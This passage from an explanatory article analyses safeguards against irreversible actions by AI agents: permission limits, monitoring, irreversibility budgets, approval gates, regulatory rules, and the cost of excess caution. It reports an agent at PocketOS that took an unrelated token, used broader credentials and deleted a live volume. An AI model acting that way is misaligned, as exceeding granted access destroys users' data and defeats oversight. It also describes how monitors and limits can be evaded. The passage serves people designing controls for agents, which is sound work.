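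They tested the algorithm on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, using the model DeepSeek-V3. Each change of instructions contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
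| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as a full restart and discarded 14.6 times fewer actions, but it used about 17% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). Its advantage over continuing was 0.29 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. The tools were simulated, so it is unclear whether undoing real actions would work as well.

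### Limiting what the agent can do

The surest way to stop an agent from deleting live data is to give it no means of deleting anything. A company can do this with credentials that allow only the operations a task needs. The storage agent's credential might let it list and disconnect volumes but not delete them. An administrator could then delete the disconnected volumes once a month.

Separate backups limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake. If the agent's credential gives it access to both the volume and its backup, one wrong command may destroy both, which PocketOS feared had happened. If the agent makes a mistake in one of 200 deletions, and the backup is under another account and unusable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, only one deletion in 20,000 causes a permanent loss. But a backup does not prevent leaks, and an extra copy gives an attacker another place to look for the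 data.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives examples of such limits from several industries. Trading firms block oversized orders before they reach the market, because nobody can undo a completed trade. Companies that let agents write software may withhold credentials for live systems or make files read-only. A customer-service agent may have no power to issue payments.

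Limits work even when the agent is badly mistaken or under an attacker's control, so they suit actions the agent never needs. They do much less for actions that are part of its job. An agent that deletes stale volumes needs permission to delete volumes, and that permission also covers live ones. If the company withholds it and nobody else deletes the stale volumes, the expected value falls from 4.95 to 0.

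Limits also have to cover every route to the same result. An agent that cannot delete a file may still be able to overwrite it, or it may find a credential with broader permissions, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### Can monitoring prevent irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but do not speak for it, argue for limits with a theorem about monitoring. In their model, irreversible events arrive at random at an average rate of $\Lambda$ per year, so the probability of at least one event in $T$ years is

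$$1-e^{-\Lambda T}.$$

If the rate is 0.1 a year, the probability is about 9.5% in one year. This probability provably does not depend on how many monitors the company has, how often they check or what they are allowed to do. Only making the dangerous action unavailable to the agent lowers it.

The result follows from the model's assumption that the rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and that nothing that happens while the agent runs can change it. Under this assumption, even switching the agent off on the first day would leave the probability at 9.5%. Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption by arguing that an irreversible action takes no time and that a monitor detects it only when it happens, so any response comes too late.

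This argument holds against a monitor that raises an alarm only after a deletion, but many irreversible actions follow visible warning signs. Before the agent at PocketOS deleted the volume, it took a token from a file unrelated to its task, and a monitor could have stopped it then. If half of all irreversible events follow such a sign and monitors stop 80% of those in time, the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.06 events per year, and the probability of at least one event in a year falls from 9.5% to 5.8%.

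Nagaraj and Lee also make an exception for actions that take some time to become irreversible. A monitor can intervene during that time, so a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged action lowers the risk. They count these measures as prevention because the company builds them in beforehand. Their conclusion that only prevention works therefore allows approval gates and delayed deletion, and excludes only monitoring that leaves no time to intervene.

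If there is a pause before an action becomes irreversible, the monitor must detect the problem early enough for someone to intervene. In one example, a trading agent's debts are growing and will reach a limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem with confidence, which leaves time to intervene. One that checks every 30 seconds needs about 17 minutes, which is too late. Similarly, an alarm that takes an hour cannot stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, but it leaves plenty of time to restore the data if it remains recoverable for two days.

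Adding monitors does not help if they all fail to detect the same problem. Five monitors that count the storage agent's deletions without recording which volumes it deletes would not detect if it began deleting live volumes at its usual rate. One monitor that checks whether each volume has been read recently would be more useful than another five that count deletions.

### Capping the total

Approval rules usually consider one action at a time, so they may miss harm that builds up from many small steps. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each tool call $a$ has a score $\iota(a)$ from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and the agent keeps a running total:

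$$I_C(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\iota(a_j).$$

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. The agent also shows its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use. A group of agents can also share a budget. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, or 40 in total, but the group has to pause at 25.

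A cap is most useful when one misunderstanding could affect many actions. Suppose the storage agent has 100 volumes from the same migration, and all of them turn out to be live. Without a cap, it could lose 100,000 points. If it has to pause after every ten deletions, the first batch loses at most 10,000. But the pause must last long enough for the damage to appear. If the billing program won't fail until the 30th and an administrator renews the budget on the 4th, the agent will go on to the next ten volumes.

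Assigning the scores is the hardest part. Sahoo bases them on whether anyone can reverse the change, how much it affects and how urgently it would need reversing, but gives no method for combining these into one number. A continuous scale requires finer judgments than sorting tools into broad classes, and experts may disagree even about the classes, since Sufi's review matched his own registry for only about half of the tools.

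Another problem with adding the scores is that five hundred actions that score 0.01 use as much of the budget as five that score 1, although the five may be far more dangerous. Sahoo gives a score of 1 to transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon, so an agent with a budget of 5 could do this five times before the budget alone made it pause. A cap therefore needs a separate approval gate for the most serious actions.

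Each renewal of the budget also needs approval, which a tired commander might give without checking. Sahoo warns that an adversary could force the agents to stop by lowering the measures of human control, which include the remaining budget. So far the budget has been demonstrated only in a written scenario, and Sahoo lists the calibration of the measures and the burden on operators as unsolved problems.

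### What developers and lawmakers prescribe

Developers' published rules combine several of these safeguards. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time, so it asks Claude to look for ways to keep working meanwhile, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But it also asks Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point.

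OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has included the idea of an agreed scope of autonomy since 2025. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for approval. An agreed limit on spending or on changes to files resembles a cap, but it doesn't use a single score for irreversibility.

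The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, override their outputs and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements address some of the weaknesses of human review, but a stop button does little to prevent an action that finishes in seconds unless the system also delays it.

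### The case against too much caution

A safeguard can prevent useful work along with harm. Wang and colleagues also tried their memory-checking gate in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, where they compared it with two simpler rules:

| Rule | Harmful actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 19.0% | 35.5% |
| Run every check | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Check when it could change the decision | 7.9% | 28.0% |

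Running every check reduced harmful actions by about two thirds but reduced completed tasks by even more. Only 55% of the actions that were safe from the start went ahead. The selective gate reduced harmful actions by more than half and completed tasks by about a fifth. The test had only 200 runs, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

Waiting for approval can also cause harm. If a filling disk puts the company at risk of losing 6 points a day, as in the earlier example, an eight-hour wait lowers the value of a good review from 7.95 to 5.95, which is still better than deleting the volume at once. If approval takes a full day, the value falls to 1.95, and immediate deletion is better.

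People may also switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. Every deletion by GPT-5.6 Sol in Vaughan's collection of reports happened in a mode with no approval requests and no sandbox. A strict gate that people often switch off can protect them less than a lenient one they leave on. Suppose a strict gate catches 80% of errors, a lenient one catches 60%, and both impose a burden of 1 per deletion. The strict gate is worth 7.95 while it is on, and the lenient one is worth 6.95. If users switch the strict gate off for 40% of deletions but always leave the lenient one on, the strict gate's average value falls to 6.75. The lenient gate is better once users switch off the strict one for more than a third of deletions.
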